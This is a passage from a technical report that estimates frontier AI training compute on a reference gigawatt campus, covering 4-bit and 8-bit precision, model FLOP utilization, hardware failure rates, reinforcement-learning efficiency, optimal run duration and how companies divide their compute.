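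A developer could also use 4-bit only in the backward pass, which does two-thirds of the arithmetic, and keep the forward pass in 8-bit. The run would then be 1.5 times as fast as an all-8-bit run. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit rounding raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model by 0.32–0.72% when applied only in the backward pass, and by 0.94–1.22% when applied only in the forward pass.

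Researchers disagree about whether the discount grows with scale. *Scaling Laws for Precision* found that the best format for a given budget was 7 to 8 bits whatever the size of the budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put it at 4 to 8 bits across a wide range of budgets, and *QuEST* (2025), using a better training method, at around 4. Kim and colleagues argue that larger runs should use more bits. Their formula for loss is:

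loss = (error from limited model size and data) + (rounding error of the forward pass) + (rounding error of the backward pass) + (minimum possible loss)

Low precision also increases the first term, but more parameters and data can shrink that term. They do not shrink the two rounding terms, so rounding makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss as runs get bigger. If 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit and 4-bit is 3 times as fast as 16-bit, the formula favors 8-bit in both passes for runs of about 5e22 FLOP or more.

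That would make 4-bit the wrong choice for any frontier run, but that conclusion extrapolates far beyond the data. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 0.9 billion parameters, trained on up to 36 billion tokens (about 2e20 FLOP). The reference run is more than 20 million times larger. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of stochastic rounding, concludes that low precision need not create a permanent floor under the error, and that the result depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens. Ultra's small gap at 6.6e24 FLOP shows that 4-bit training can work far above 5e22 FLOP, but without a matching 8-bit run we can't tell which format would have made better use of the chips.

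8-bit FLOP is the safer unit for a 2030 estimate. A forecaster who expects 4-bit training on GB200-class chips could raise the total by up to about 50%, but the experiments don't support doubling it.

### Comparing runs and legal thresholds

The reference campus's 4.4e27 FLOP is 110 times the 4e25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But the campus figure assumes 8-bit training, while Meta trained in 16-bit, in which its H100s can do only half as many operations per second. In the same format, the campus offers 55 times as much compute as Meta's run. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 would need about 6 GW also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit. Without it, the run would need about 11 GW.

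Format also matters when someone estimates the FLOP of a past run from its chip-hours. If the developer trained in 8-bit but the analyst multiplies the hours by the 16-bit peak, the estimate will be half the true count, unless the utilization figure also refers to the 16-bit peak.

Legal thresholds use raw operation counts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 floating-point operations. The Act's definition of such an operation doesn't specify a number of bits, so on that wording a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Changing the format alone would not move a model across the threshold, because training the same model on the same data takes about the same number of operations. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit would only shorten the time the campus needs to reach the threshold, from about 11 hours to about 5.

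## Utilization during training

The reference campus has a peak rate of 1.7e21 FLOP/s, but only 30% of that counts toward training in this calculation. This overall utilization is the product of model FLOP utilization (MFU), at 35%, and availability, at 86%. MFU drops when chips wait for data or repeat work during the run, and availability drops when equipment failures stop the run, which may also lose progress.

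### What MFU counts

MFU divides the arithmetic the model requires by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (peak FLOP/s per accelerator × accelerators × seconds)

Active parameters are those the model uses to process one token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so its active parameters may be a tenth of the total or less.

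*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter per token.

This count leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. Attention added about 2% in the main training run of Beam, an MoE language model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts attention, which makes up 22% of the arithmetic for its 8-billion-parameter model that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. Two teams with the same model and the same training speed could therefore report MFUs that differ by almost 30% if only one of them counts attention.

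Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 to 8 operations, so a run with an HFU of 40% would have an MFU of 30%. The campus formula needs MFU because the repeated operations don't train the model any further. Writers sometimes confuse the two. For example, the table of assumptions in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* labels its 30% "Hardware FLOP Utilization (MFU)".

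The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools report is the share of time in which a chip is running any program, so it is much less informative than MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for its memory still counts as busy.

MFU also depends on which peak is the denominator. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the 16-bit peak. On a GB200, an MFU of 40% by that measure would be 10% of the 4-bit peak.

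### How running chips lose time

Developers have to split a large model among many GPUs, and splitting it too finely wastes arithmetic capacity. GPT-3's layers are 12,288 numbers wide. In their 2025 benchmarks, Patel and Nishball divided each layer among four GPUs, which gave each a slice 3,072 wide. Dividing each layer among all eight GPUs in the server would have cut the slices to 1,536, and each GPU would have done less arithmetic for every number it read from memory.

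The GPUs also have to exchange results, which lowers utilization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts this loss at roughly 10–15% when 64 GPUs split a model's parameters. Longer texts increase this traffic. When Meta lengthened the texts it used to train Llama 3 405B from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, MFU fell from 41% to 38%.

Pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU handles a few layers, causes idle time at the start and end of every batch. The last GPU can't begin until the first results reach it, and the first GPU runs out of new work before the last one finishes. If the software cuts the batch into equal pieces, the idle share in a simple pipeline is:

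idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

Four stages sit idle 25% of the time with 9 pieces and 15% with 17, which matches the range *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives for four stages. More pieces would reduce the idle time further, but this requires either smaller pieces, which eventually make the arithmetic inefficient, or larger batches, which eventually add little to what the model learns from each update.

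In MoE models, GPUs can also sit idle when too many tokens go to one expert, because they have to wait for the GPUs that hold it. Developers can push the model to spread its tokens evenly, but Beam's developers found that this could limit how much the experts specialized, and they turned the balancing off in a later phase of training. MoE models also put more strain on the network. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google's older H100 cloud systems had an MFU about 10% below average for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and 15–20% below average for an MoE model.

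Because the GPUs work in step, a single slow machine can delay the whole cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's software for finding such machines. The software collects timing data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the ones that join each exchange last. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang, the software identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

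### Why failures grow with cluster size

In ordinary synchronized training, one broken GPU or cable stops the run, so a cluster with ten times as many parts stops about ten times as often. For example, Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated that if each GPU's network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 such links will have its first link failure after about 26 minutes.

Four sets of figures give an idea of the failure rate from all causes:

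| Cluster | Interruptions | Per 10,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, recurring job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.9 |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s | 419 unexpected in 54 days | 4.7 |
| Beam, 6,144 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 7.7 |
| Meta, about 100,000 H100s | One every 18 minutes | 8.0 |

The first row assumes eight GPUs per server. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes rather than every 18. The rate comes from a cluster whose operators had already spent years removing common faults, and a new, larger cluster would probably have new ones. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, and GPU memory faults were the most common hardware cause.

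Each failure costs the time to restart and the time to redo any work since the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's state:

availability = 1 − (restart time + redone work) ÷ time between failures

Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. The software has to replace the broken machine, reconnect every GPU, load the checkpoint and run an unusually slow first training step. Reconnecting alone takes about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000.

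The next table applies the lowest and highest failure rates to clusters of different sizes. It assumes that each restart takes 10 minutes and that no work has to be redone.

| GPUs | Time between failures, low rate | Availability | Time between failures, high rate | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 313 min | 97% | 113 min | 91% |
| 32,000 | 157 min | 94% | 56 min | 82% |
| 100,000 | 50 min | 80% | 18 min | 44% |
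| 341,000 | 15 min | 32% | 5 min | 0% |

On the reference campus, the high failure rate leaves no time for training, because the next failure usually occurs before the restart finishes. Even the low rate would make a fully synchronized run impractical.

Work redone after failures makes these numbers worse. In Patel and Nishball's 2024 example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and each step takes two seconds. A failure just before the next save wastes 229 GPU-days. Saving more often reduces that loss but pauses training more often. Copying the lost state from another GPU's memory instead cuts the waste to about 4 GPU-days.

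For restarts in Beam's run, the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but the run lost about 47 minutes of progress per recovery, excluding 1.7 days when the cluster had other uses. Redone steps and a few long stops presumably account for most of the difference. Availability was 77% over the whole run but rose to 92% in the last 3.4 days, after engineers had fixed a series of problems.

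Beam's GPUs also typically needed 34 minutes after each restart to get back to 90% of their normal speed. The report counts this slowdown as lower MFU instead of lower availability. The slowdown reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%. A cluster that failed every 18 minutes and recovered this slowly would hardly ever reach full speed.

### Training through a failure

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most full restarts by dividing the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts and the other 11 keep training. To rejoin, the group copies the latest state from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to that step, which leaves all the copies identical again.

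They calculate that this raises availability from 44% to 80%, assuming each failure stalls the run for a total of three minutes. In their one test on 98,000 GPUs, however, the run stalled for about three minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when the group rejoined, which would put availability at about 72%. The three-minute total seems to depend on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at that scale.

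If the reference campus used the same method with three-minute stalls, its availability would be just under 80% at the low failure rate and about 40% at the high one. At 40% availability, an overall utilization of 30% would require an MFU of 75%, well above any published result for a large run. A campus of this size therefore needs more reliable hardware than the high rate implies, or faster recovery. *SPARe* (2026) proposes adding redundant computation to ordinary checkpoints, and reports a 40–50% gain in training time on a simulated cluster of 600,000 H100s.

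Operators also keep spare machines running to replace broken ones quickly. Spares use power and count toward the campus's GPUs but do no training while they wait. GB200 racks may need more spares. Patel and Nishball warned in 2024 that one failed GPU could take all 72 in a rack out of service, and a year later they reported that the copper connections inside these racks were still unreliable.

### DeepSeek-V3

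DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Its utilization follows from these figures:

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required arithmetic | 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Chip time | 2.66e6 hours × 3,600 | 9.6e9 GPU-seconds |
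| Rate achieved per GPU | 3.3e24 ÷ 9.6e9 | 3.4e14 FLOP/s |
| Share of 8-bit peak | 3.4e14 ÷ 1.98e15 | 17% |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 3.4e14 ÷ 9.9e14 | 35% |

Both percentages describe the same run. Only part of the work was in 8-bit, so neither peak is exactly the speed the chips could have reached.

The campus formula uses the 8-bit peak, so the matching utilization is 17%. The reference run would then be 2.5e27 FLOP instead of 4.4e27. Combining the 35% with the 8-bit peak would give 5.1e27, twice what DeepSeek's performance supports. If the GPU-hours include interruptions, the 17% is already overall utilization, and multiplying it by availability would count those interruptions twice.

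The number of active parameters also needs checking. Epoch AI's analysis of decentralized training lists 31 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which would lower the 8-bit result to under 15%. But the same analysis gives the model 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, which implies about 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion.

### Results from other runs

MFUs in Epoch AI's database of notable models range from 17% to 55%, and Epoch AI estimates about 34% for GPT-4. ByteDance's MegaScale system, described in 2024, reached 55%, the top of this range, for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. EPRI gives a narrower usual range of 30–40% and found no clear trend over time, since better software has to offset the difficulty of running larger clusters.

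Most of these models were trained in 16-bit, and EPRI cautions that utilization may be lower in 8-bit. In Patel and Nishball's 2025 benchmarks, Llama 3 405B on 2,304 H100s reached 54% of peak in 16-bit and 43% in 8-bit. Switching to 8-bit doubled the peak but made training only about 1.6 times as fast, because communication and memory access take up a larger share of the time when the arithmetic speeds up.

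Better software can raise MFU considerably on the same chips. Patel and Nishball trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software from 2024. Between January and December, MFU rose from 34% to 54% in 16-bit precision and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit precision. Such gains can't continue for long, because even perfect utilization would be only a 3.3-fold improvement over the reference case's 30%.

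No public results from newer clusters have matched these yet. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks. Beam is a later example on Blackwell hardware, but its cluster was small by frontier standards. The only 2026 figure for clusters above 100,000 chips is second-hand. The Information reported that xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had an MFU of about 11%, according to a person who saw an internal memo. That could be an average over small experiments as well as large training runs.

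| Run | Chips | MFU | Format of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | 55% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100s | 41% | 16-bit |
| Llama 3 405B benchmark | 2,304 H100s | 54% or 43% | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Meta's test of group recovery | 98,000 H100s | 45% or 23% | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800s | 35% or 17% | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Beam | 6,144 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 18% | 16-bit |
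| xAI | About 500,000 GPUs | 11% | Not stated |

The two Llama rows come from separate runs in each format. The rows for DeepSeek and Meta's test each compare one measured speed with both peaks. Meta's test ran at 450 teraFLOP/s (4.5e14 FLOP/s) per GPU.

Whether 30% overall utilization is realistic for 8-bit training depends heavily on the type of model. If the 41% MFU of Llama 3 405B, a dense model, fell in 8-bit by the same proportion as in the benchmarks, it would be about 33%, and 90% availability would bring overall utilization to 29%. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam, which are MoE models, did much worse. Beam's 18% MFU and 77% availability multiply to 14% of the 16-bit peak, or 7% of the 8-bit peak. At that level, the reference run would yield only about 1e27 FLOP.

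Frontier developers may do better than Beam, since they have larger engineering teams and rarely publish their results. GB200 racks should also suit MoE models, because 72 GPUs share the fastest network. Still, sustaining 30% of 8-bit peak is an optimistic assumption for a campus that trains large MoE models, because it would exceed every MoE result in the table.

### Reinforcement learning

The figures so far mostly describe pretraining, in which the model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), much of the chip time goes to generating the model's own attempts at a task. Software or another model grades these attempts, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely.

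Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time and has to read its active parameters from memory for each one. A GPU in a GB200 rack can do 5e15 8-bit operations per second but read only 8e12 bytes per second, so it needs to do about 625 operations per byte to stay busy. An 8-bit parameter is one byte and is used in two operations per token, so the GPU has to work on more than 300 texts at once to approach its peak.

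An MoE model needs an even larger batch of texts, because each token uses only some of the experts. With 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, the batch grows to more than 5,000 texts, spread over all the GPUs that share a copy of the model. Each text also needs its own key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens and must be kept in memory and reread for every new token.

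*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the model's MFU averaged about 21% in pretraining and was consistently well below 10% in post-training, the later stage that includes RL. It attributes this to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronization, evaluations and small batches. Training EngGPT2 took only 5.7e22 FLOP in total, so its developers had less reason to optimize than a frontier company would.

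Beam's developers used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and up to 8,576 separate GPUs for writing tokens. Suppose an RL run divides its GPUs in that proportion, trains once on every token it writes, and has an MFU of 20% on its training GPUs. Those GPUs are 18% of the total, so their work equals 3.7% of the cluster's peak. Writing a token takes 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so writing adds a third as much work as training and brings the cluster's utilization to about 5%.

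This estimate depends on what the analyst counts as training compute. It falls to 3.7% if the analyst leaves out the compute used to write attempts, and would rise if the count included attempts that the model writes but never trains on. Many tasks also require the model to run code or search the web, and capacity can sit unused while the model waits for the result.

Availability can be higher in RL than in pretraining because the GPUs that generate text don't need to stay synchronized, so one can fail without stopping the run. In Beam's system, software could replace a failed generation machine without restarting the trainers. The higher availability does not make up for RL's low MFU.

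An assumption of 30% utilization is therefore too high for the RL part of a run. The overestimate matters more as RL takes up more of the run, and Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW run to go to RL attempts and to generating training data. If the reference campus spent half its time on pretraining at 30% utilization and half on RL at 5%, its average utilization would be 17.5%, and the 100-day total would fall from 4.4e27 to 2.6e27 FLOP.

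## Run duration and the share of a campus given to one run

The developer chooses the last two factors in the formula, which are the number of days the run lasts and the fraction of the campus's chips it uses. The reference case assumes a 100-day run on all the chips, which yields 4.4e27 FLOP. Training compute is proportional to each factor, so half the chips running for 200 days would do the same amount, or slightly more because a smaller cluster breaks down less often.

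### What counts as one run

Duration is the calendar time from a run's first training step to its last, including stops, since overall utilization already allows for downtime.

Developers usually pretrain a model once and then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), which can take months and may happen on different chips. They can also build several products on one pretrained model. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that RL took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying models.

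The two stages need separate durations because RL uses the chips much less efficiently. At the 5% utilization estimated earlier, another 100 days of RL would add only about 7e26 FLOP to the reference run's 4.4e27.

Release dates are a poor guide to how long a training run lasted. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's main training run for GPT-4.5 probably began in May 2024 and ended that September, but OpenAI did not release the model until February 2025.

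### How long known runs lasted

Few developers disclose the length of their largest runs, so some of these figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 or 90 | Sources disagree |
| GPT-4 | 90–100 | Unconfirmed reports |
| Grok 3 | about 120 | Time from the cluster's opening to the end of pretraining |
| GPT-4.5 | 90–165 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Falcon-180B | 180 | Disclosed |

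Epoch AI lists the Llama 3.1 405B training run at 72 days, and EPRI lists it at 90. Meta's other figures fit the shorter run slightly better. At 41% MFU, 16,000 H100s running without interruption would need 71 days to do 4e25 FLOP, or 79 days at 90% availability.

The Grok 3 figure may be too high because it is based on the assumption that xAI started the run as soon as the cluster opened. For GPT-4.5, the number of chips is even less certain than the duration. Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

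### Are runs getting longer?

Training runs have grown longer, but the estimated rate depends on which models the analyst includes. EPRI reports growth of 26% a year since 2010 for notable models, a broad group that includes influential and widely used systems. For frontier models, which it defines here as those among the ten largest by training compute at release, it reports growth of about 50% a year since 2018. Epoch AI separately analyzed 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found growth of 40% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–50%.

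EPRI expects growth in run duration to slow to 10–20% a year. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and if their duration grew 26% a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. A developer that trained for that long would be using old methods by the end, and its competitors could release several models in the meantime. EPRI notes that leading companies were releasing new models every couple of months in 2024 and early 2025.

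The next table starts from 100 days in 2025 and applies each growth rate for five years. The last column holds the reference campus's chips and utilization constant, so it shows only the effect of duration.

| Growth per year | Duration in 2030 | Compute on the reference campus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 161 days | 7.1e27 FLOP |
| 15% | 201 days | 8.9e27 FLOP |
| 20% | 249 days | 1.1e28 FLOP |
| 26% | 318 days | 1.4e28 FLOP |
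| 40% | 538 days | 2.4e28 FLOP |
| 50% | 759 days | 3.4e28 FLOP |

The last two rows are implausible, since a run of 538 or 759 days would have to start in 2028 or 2029 to finish in 2030. But there is still little evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI's 40% trend implies that a typical frontier run will last about seven months in late 2026, longer than any run in the table of known durations. Too few developers publish durations to show whether the trend has held.

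OpenAI's recent training of GPT-5 suggests that competition limits how long developers train their models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have used more compute, but that this would have taken more time, and market pressure probably made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

### The economic limit on duration

A developer with a fixed finish date has to choose when to start. Starting early gives the run more time, while waiting gives it better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the start date that gets the most out of a fixed budget.

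Let *S* be the start date and *E* the finish date, both in years, and let *g* be the continuous rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. The run uses whatever is available at the start, so its useful output is:

output ∝ e^(*gS*) × (*E* − *S*)

The first term grows as the start moves later, and the second shrinks. The derivative with respect to *S* is proportional to:

e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*E* − *S*) − 1]

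The derivative is zero when the run's duration, *E* − *S*, equals 1/*g*. Starting later would increase the output of a longer run, where the derivative is positive, and reduce the output of a shorter one. The best duration is therefore 1/*g*.

Considering a one-day delay gives the same result. For a 100-day run, the delay loses 1% of the training time, so it is worthwhile only if chips and algorithms improve by more than 1% a day. For a 1,000-day run, the threshold is 0.1% a day.

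*g* is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. If chip efficiency grows 33% a year, *g* is ln 1.33 = 0.285. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same result, which adds ln 3 = 1.099 to *g*.

| What improves while the developer waits | *g* per year | Best duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.285 | 3.5 years |
| Algorithms only | 1.099 | 10.9 months |
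| Chips and algorithms | 1.384 | 8.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues measured chip progress in FLOP per dollar because they assumed a fixed budget. A campus has a fixed power supply, so the relevant rate is growth in FLOP per watt. The two rates are close (Epoch AI's recent estimate for FLOP per dollar is 35% a year), so switching between them hardly affects the result.

The 2022 calculation gave 1.2 years for chips and algorithms together, which is the source of the 14–15 month limit that EPRI cites. The calculation based its estimate of algorithmic progress on image recognition, where algorithms had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and got 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's 40% trend, frontier runs would reach that limit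 around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months, threefold progress a year, and fourfold progress a year. With 33% annual chip growth, they give best durations of 9.1, 8.7 and 7.2 months. Epoch AI's wider range of twofold to sixfold progress a year gives 12.3 to 5.8 months. A year-long run would therefore be best only if algorithmic progress slowed to about twofold a year.

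### How much a shorter run loses

The optimum is broad, so a run can be much shorter than the best duration and lose little useful output. The table compares runs that finish on the same date. Useful output combines the number of operations with the quality of the algorithms, and is shown as a share of what the best duration would achieve.

| Duration | Compute on the reference campus | Useful output if chips and algorithms improve | Useful output if only algorithms improve |
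|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 2.2e27 FLOP | 43% | 35% |
| 100 days | 4.4e27 FLOP | 71% | 61% |
| 200 days | 8.8e27 FLOP | 97% | 90% |
| 264 days | 1.2e28 FLOP | 100% | 98% |
| 332 days | 1.5e28 FLOP | 97% | 100% |
| 500 days | 2.2e28 FLOP | 77% | 91% |

The compute column rises with run length because the campus does the same number of operations every day. A 500-day run does about 50% more operations than a 332-day run, but it has to start almost six months earlier, with less efficient algorithms. The arithmetic alone sets no upper limit, so a forecast of the most FLOP a campus could deliver in one run requires a judgment about how long a sensible developer would train.

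### Objections to the duration model

The model assumes that the developer buys new chips on the day the run starts. A campus that is already full will have the same chips next month, so a later start benefits only from better algorithms. The best duration then rises from 8.7 to 10.9 months. Chips also improve in jumps, when a new generation ships, so a delay of a few weeks often brings no better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues expect this to shift the best duration by a few months at most.

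A developer may also be able to add chips during the run. In the original model, growing budgets were another reason to wait, and including them alongside better chips and algorithms cut the best duration to 6.5 months. But developers who can spend new money on chips partway through do not need to wait for it. A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 allows for this and gives a best duration of 10.2 months. That case still uses the old estimate of algorithmic progress, and with threefold progress the same equation gives less than seven months. Adding chips is possible on a campus that opens in stages, but not on one that already uses its whole power supply.

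Another assumption is that developers cannot change their algorithms after the run begins. If they can adopt some improvements partway through, they lose less by starting early, which makes longer runs more attractive.

The fixed finish date is also artificial, since most developers could release a model a month late if it were worth the wait. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the model with the most compute in any quarter will tend to come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. This argument holds only if the companies have similar budgets, because a company with three times as many chips could train for half as long and still use more compute.

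The model also leaves out the disadvantages of releasing late. A company that trains for nine months may lose customers to a rival that releases after four, even if its own AI model is eventually better. Uncertainty also favors shorter runs, because a long run ties up chips while unexpected discoveries could make its design obsolete. Bugs can also force developers to discard part of a run.

The chips have other uses before and after the run. The calculation counts only what they contribute to one trained model, so a 100-day run appears to waste 29–39% of the possible output. If the chips earn money or test new ideas during the rest of the year, much of that output is not wasted.

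Most of these objections point to shorter runs, so 1/*g* works better as an upper limit than as a prediction. In its 2024 estimates for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months. Runs of that length on the reference campus would use 2.7e27 to 1.2e28 FLOP. Durations of 100 to 200 days have the best support because they cover most known runs and EPRI's central projection. Anyone who uses a full year in the calculation should explain why the developer would wait that long.

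### How companies divide their compute

Chips that an operator does not assign to the main run may serve users, run experiments, generate training data or train smaller models. Most of the evidence describes whole companies rather than individual campuses.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that a company could use as much as 80% of its computing capacity for training when it starts a large run. The figure comes from a theoretical argument that a company should use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. If training compute quadruples each year, a company serving its current model with one unit of compute will need four units to train the next, or 80% of the total. If training compute only doubled each year, the share would be 67%.

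Figures for training alone are lower when based on actual spending. In its summary of the 2025 EPRI paper, Epoch AI says AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. The table combines training with experiments because companies define the two differently.

| Company and period | Training and experiments | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Google, about 2019–2021 | 40% | 60% |
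| Facebook, 2022 paper | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The Google and Facebook rows, which EPRI collected, measure energy or power and predate the race to build large language models. The other rows measure spending. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research spread over several years. It assumed the research cost covered two years, which raised OpenAI's total for training and research in 2024 to $5 billion.

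The 2025 figures for Anthropic are also estimates. Epoch AI used a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and inferred from its revenue and profit margin that it spent $2.7 billion on serving customers.

Anthropic's IPO filing provides firmer evidence. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of this and free users at most 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, paying customers took at most 44%.

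The shift toward training and research happened while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, so rapid growth in use does not necessarily reduce the share left for training. But Anthropic also says customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it might have given them a larger share if it had had more chips.

### The final training run

Developers use most of their training and experiment compute for work other than the final runs that produce released models, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating data and training models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed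 their shares.

These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs from their FLOP, using assumed ranges for utilization and chip prices. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving it out would lower the company's share to around 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the final run's share of total FLOP is probably higher.

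OpenAI's 9.6% share of R&D spending is about 7% of all its computing in 2024. If a campus gave 7% of its chips to one run, the reference total would fall from 4.4e27 to about 3e26 FLOP. But it would be a mistake to apply a company's annual share to a single campus.

One reason is that a training run lasts only part of the year. A run that used every chip a company owned for 100 days would use only 27% of its annual compute. OpenAI's 2024 spending of $6.8 billion would have rented an average of about 390,000 H100s at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which would be 10–26% of that average while the run lasted, compared with the 7% annual share for all of OpenAI's final runs together.

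The other reason is that a company can serve users from other sites and keep its best-connected campus for training, because the chips that serve users do not need to be in one large, tightly connected cluster. xAI appears to have used all of its original Memphis cluster for Grok 3, since it trained the model on at least 100,000 H100s and the cluster held about that many.

Giving a whole campus to one run is harder when that campus makes up much of the company's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers together had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The reference campus has 860,000, about half as many, so a company of that size would have to fit all its other work into the remaining half of its capacity during the run.

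Owners may also prefer to keep a campus available for other uses. EPRI reports that the Indiana campus Amazon is building for Anthropic could support a single very large run, but that Amazon may use it for smaller models or for serving users if nobody needs a run of that size. A campus can also have several tenants, so one tenant's run might be unable to use the whole site. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data center capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

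A campus share of 100% is therefore suitable for calculating the largest possible run, and xAI's example shows that it is realistic for a cluster of 100,000 chips. On a gigawatt campus, the owner would have to clear the site of other work. The reference run would be 3.5e27 FLOP at an 80% share and 1.5e27 FLOP at a one-third share. The lower figure would suit a campus that handles all of a company's work in the equal three-way split.

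### Training across linked campuses

A run can also span more than one campus. The usual approach is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others over dedicated fiber. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings in this way, and NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI modeled a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites on a 4,800 km network. Exchanging gradients would take about 0.22 seconds after every 4.8 seconds of computation, adding less than 5% to the training time.

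The 5% figure depends on very large batches. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per batch, extrapolating from smaller experiments, while the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 had 63 million. With 63-million-token batches, the same sites would compute for only about 0.27 seconds between exchanges, and the exchanges would add around 80% to the training time unless they overlapped with the computation.

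Epoch AI estimates that the network between sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But long fiber routes need permits, and the network requires extra engineering and adds links that can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get before linking distant ones. RL and generating training data need less communication than pretraining, so developers could spread that work across sites more easily and leave more of the main campus for pretraining.

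## Published conversions compared

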